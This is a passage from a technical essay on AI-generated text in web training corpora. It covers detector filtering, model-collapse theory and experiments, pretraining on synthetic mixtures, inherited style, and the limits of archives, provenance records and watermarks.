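For non-English pages, the table uses the measured sensitivity of 36.3% and an assumed false-positive rate of 1%. The filter removes little more than a third of the AI pages, and the remaining share of AI text is as low as for English only because there were fewer AI pages to begin with. If 330 of these pages were AI text, AI text would still make up 24% of the pages left after filtering.

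The filter has a false-positive rate of 28.5% on bilingual pages, so it discards more human-written pages than AI-generated ones. A developer who wants text in less common languages might reasonably leave bilingual pages unfiltered.

The AI pages that a detector misses will also tend to be the ones that read most like human writing, such as pages that someone edited heavily or that came from a new model. Whether these pages do less harm in training depends on how AI text causes harm.

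### Training on the output of earlier models

The best-known work on this question is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). In their setup, the first model trains on human data and generates a new dataset of the same size. Each later model trains only on the dataset generated by the model before it. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which models lose rare kinds of content, from late collapse, in which their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

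The simplest case uses numbers instead of text. Suppose that the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². A "model" is then just an estimate of these two quantities from *n* numbers x₁ to xₙ. The estimated mean is their average, x̄, and the estimated variance is

s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

To find its expected value, rewrite the sum as

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

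The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The average of *n* numbers has variance σ²/n, so the second term has an expected value of σ². Therefore

E[s²] = (nσ² − σ²) / n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

The variance estimate is slightly too small on average, because the sample lies closer to its own mean, x̄, than to the true mean. If the next generation draws its *n* numbers from the fitted curve, the same thing happens again. After *k* generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ times the original.

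With 100 numbers per generation, 90% of the variance remains after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. With a million numbers per generation, 99.99% remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the downward bias but does not prevent collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in almost every run still goes to zero. Suppose, for example, that each generation multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together give 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

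Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations this takes grows in proportion to *n*. They also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. The chance that a word appearing *c* times in the original data survives *k* generations is at least 1 − e^(−c/k). The chance of surviving 100 generations is therefore at least 63% for a word that appears 100 times, and at least 1% for a word that appears once.

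Language models train on trillions of tokens, and only a few generations of them have appeared since 2022, so sampling error alone can't have erased much except very rare material. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that a neural network may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and that its training procedure may favour some patterns over others. More data does not remove these errors, and they can accumulate over generations.

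Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it passages of 64 tokens and had it predict the next 64. They fine-tuned each new generation on the previous one's predictions. When they included none of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points from a baseline of 34, the score after training on the real articles. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours when given a prompt about medieval church towers.

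In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The first version was also severe because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so produces less varied text than ordinary sampling.

### When human text remains in the mix

Discarding all earlier data in every generation is a poor description of how developers work. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with a setting in which each generation adds its output to everything that came before. They used linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If *C* is the error of the first model, the error of generation *k* is

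with replacement: C × k

with accumulation: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

When each generation's data is added to the earlier data, generation *i* makes up 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise shifts the model by a factor of 1/i and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 1.63 times the original with accumulation, compared with 100 times when each generation's data replaces the previous data.

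This process adds no new human data, so after 100 generations the original human data make up only 1% of the total. The error stays bounded anyway, because the early synthetic data came from models that were still close to the original. The human share alone therefore does not determine whether a model collapses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Loss, a measure of prediction error, rose over the generations with replacement and stayed level or fell with accumulation. Loss still rose, but more slowly, when a purely synthetic dataset grew to the same size, so the benefit of accumulation came from keeping the old data as well as from having more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about losing the variety of human writing.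 In the same paper, image models slowly got worse even with accumulation.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) simulated more schedules. With synthetic data only, models collapsed completely when the sample size grew in proportion to the number of generations, but the error stayed bounded when the sample size grew with the square of that number. Under other schedules, estimates improved from one generation to the next even though the data included synthetic samples.

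Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also used linear regression, but with a single round of training on a fixed mixture. Suppose that the true weights are w₁, that the synthetic data follow slightly wrong weights w₂, and that a fraction *p* of the data is synthetic. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of the two:

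(1 − p)w₁ + p·w₂ = w₁ + p(w₂ − w₁)

Its squared error is then p² × D, where *D* is the error of a model trained only on synthetic data. More data of the same kind can't reduce this error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this effect strong model collapse.

The result is milder than the word "collapse" suggests. The floor is a ten-thousandth of *D* with 1% synthetic data, a hundredth with 10%, and about a ninth with 33%. A floor that low matters only to developers who have already reduced every other source of error to a similar level.

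The result also assumes that adding more synthetic data doesn't change the direction of their error. If the generating models improve, *D* shrinks and so does the floor. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the mismatch can harm larger models more, although the effect may reverse beyond a certain size. On the same problem, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) showed that synthetic data can also help by reducing the part of the error left over from the model's starting point.

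These two theories conflict less than their titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean an error that stops falling, which could happen even if the error never grows without limit.

### Pretraining on mixtures

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment since then, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. A small model, Mistral 7B, produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

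| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets |
| Rephrased only | No faster, and predicted to be worse for larger models |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

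The best share of synthetic text in the training data was usually about 30% for rephrased pages and lower for generated textbooks. A more capable generator did not always help, since text from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion.

These results rule out the strongest version of the 2024 theory, that any noticeable amount of synthetic text makes a model worse. Kang and colleagues also estimate the loss each mixture would reach with unlimited data and model size. Nearly every mixture with synthetic text has a lower estimated loss than web pages alone. But so do textbooks alone, which did much worse than web pages in the actual runs, so I would put little weight on these estimates.

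The experiment has limits that matter for the open web. Each model trained only once, so errors could not build up over generations of models. The web pages were unfiltered, and rephrasing cleans up a messy page much as a filter would, so a developer with a good filter may gain less from rephrasing. Kang and colleagues measured loss on other text, which is a poor guide to factual accuracy or reasoning.

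Later work on rephrasing has checked for leaked benchmark questions, which could inflate test scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched the generated text for ten-word sequences that also appear in the tests. In the worst case it flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, which is too few to explain a large improvement.

### Is edited text safer than generated text?

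The gap between rephrased pages and model-written textbooks suggests that AI-edited text is less of a problem for pretraining than text a model writes from scratch. A rephrased page still contains information from a person, while a textbook chapter generated from a keyword contains only information already in the model. Most AI-edited papers resemble the rephrased pages. Their measurements come from laboratories and patients, and using a model to improve the wording of the discussion adds no false data as long as the meaning stays the same.

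The comparison is inexact because the best mixtures combined rephrased pages with ordinary web text, so the training data still contained plenty of unpolished human prose. When an author publishes only the edited version of a paper, the human draft never reaches a training corpus. If nearly all authors edited their new papers with a model, the scientific part of the corpus would look more like the "rephrased only" row, which brought no advantage and did worse as models grew. Older papers would still supply human wording, but they wouldn't cover new subjects.

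Much of the AI text on the web is probably closer to the textbooks. A company that asks a chatbot for 500 articles on home repair supplies little beyond the titles. Detectors can't show how much of the web is like this, because they often give the same label to a page generated from a title and one generated from a person's detailed notes.

### Which setting does the web resemble?

Unlike in the replacement setting, developers keep old snapshots of the web, as the Olmo 3 data show, and people continue to publish.

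Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a setting much closer to this. In each round, a developer adds a batch of new data to everything collected before. A fraction *a* of the batch comes from the current model and the rest from the real source, and the developer can't tell which is which. They proved for Gaussian data that the estimates converge to the truth for any fixed *a* below 1, and even if the real fraction of each batch shrinks towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough.

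The speed depends heavily on *a*. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the estimated mean falls as fast as it would with human data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, with equal batches, the squared error after *t* rounds falls in proportion to

t^(−2(1 − a))

Halving the squared error requires doubling the number of rounds with purely human data, quadrupling it when 75% of each batch is synthetic, and multiplying it by 32 at 90%. The AI share of new web pages is 35% to 50%, at or just below the point where the slowdown begins.

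A Gaussian curve is a very simple stand-in for language, and the effects of training on web text could be better or worse than this setting suggests. AI text on the web comes from many models, and people choose some of what they publish, so errors may partly cancel or never appear online. But AI pages also differ from human ones in consistent ways, such as their more positive tone. A consistent difference produces the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, and continued human publishing does not remove that floor.

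The evidence therefore suggests a limited, lasting distortion rather than a runaway collapse. Filtering would reduce this distortion more than the page counts suggest, because the floor depends on the square of the AI share. Cutting the share from 33% to 12.4%, as in the English example, would lower the floor to about a seventh of its previous level, if the remaining AI pages were as different from human writing as the removed ones.

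### Inheriting an earlier model's style

One likely distortion is in style. Much of the overuse of words such as "crucial" arises after pretraining, when developers tune a model. Once people publish the tuned model's text, it becomes part of the next model's pretraining data, and that model learns the overused words as ordinary usage. Visokay and colleagues warn that future models could write less like people and more like earlier models.

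Suppose that a word appears in 0.1% of human passages and 3% of AI passages. In a corpus with 12% AI text, it appears in

0.88 × 0.1% + 0.12 × 3% ≈ 0.45%

of passages. A model that reproduced this corpus faithfully would use the word 4.5 times as often as people do, before any tuning. With 1% AI text, it would use the word only about 1.3 times as often. A small AI share can therefore change the frequency of a marker word a great deal while hardly affecting a model's overall loss.

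Some evidence suggests that models pick up subtle features of their training data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-Filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* found that neural networks can identify which of several public corpora a passage came from much more accurately than people can, even though the corpora all derive from Common Crawl and were filtered similarly. If small differences in filtering leave a recognisable trace that survives training, a growing share of chatbot prose probably leaves one too.

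A direct test would compare how often marker words appear in the output of untuned models trained on old and new snapshots. Hugging Face's small models, two for each snapshot, would suit this well. Inherited style is easier to correct than lost knowledge, since developers can change style in later training but can't restore a rare fact that the model never saw.

### Old archives, provenance records and watermarks

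The surest way to avoid chatbot text is to use pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that whoever collected data early has an advantage, but Common Crawl's old snapshots are free to everyone. The snapshot's date is more reliable than the date on the page, since site owners sometimes replace old text. Developers can also compare a recent page with its older copies and keep the passages that have not changed.

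Even old archives contain some machine text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus from Common Crawl, and found significant amounts of machine-generated text, including machine translation. The larger problem is that old text becomes outdated. A model trained only on pages from before December 2022 would have no information about later elections, medicines or software, or about ChatGPT. Old archives can preserve the variety of human language, but developers also need newer pages to cover what has happened since.

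Provenance records are information about a text's origin, attached when someone creates or publishes it. Shumailov and colleagues propose that the companies that build and deploy language models share this information, but acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could track AI text at scale. Publishers who fill sites with AI articles under invented names have no reason to label them. Provenance records would also have the weaknesses of disclosure statements in papers. Many authors omit those statements, and those who include them don't have to say how much a model wrote.

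A watermark records in the wording itself that a model produced the text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two each time the model chooses a word, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words. Suppose they make up 50% of human text and 60% of watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 200 words would contain about 120 favoured words, compared with about 100 in human text, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. In a 50-word passage, the difference is only 1.4 standard deviations, too small to identify watermarked text reliably.

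Editing weakens the signal in the same way. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word passage, the expected count falls to 110, which is again 1.4 standard deviations above chance. A watermark also works only if the developer adds it and shares a way to check it. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off, and nobody can add one to AI text already online.
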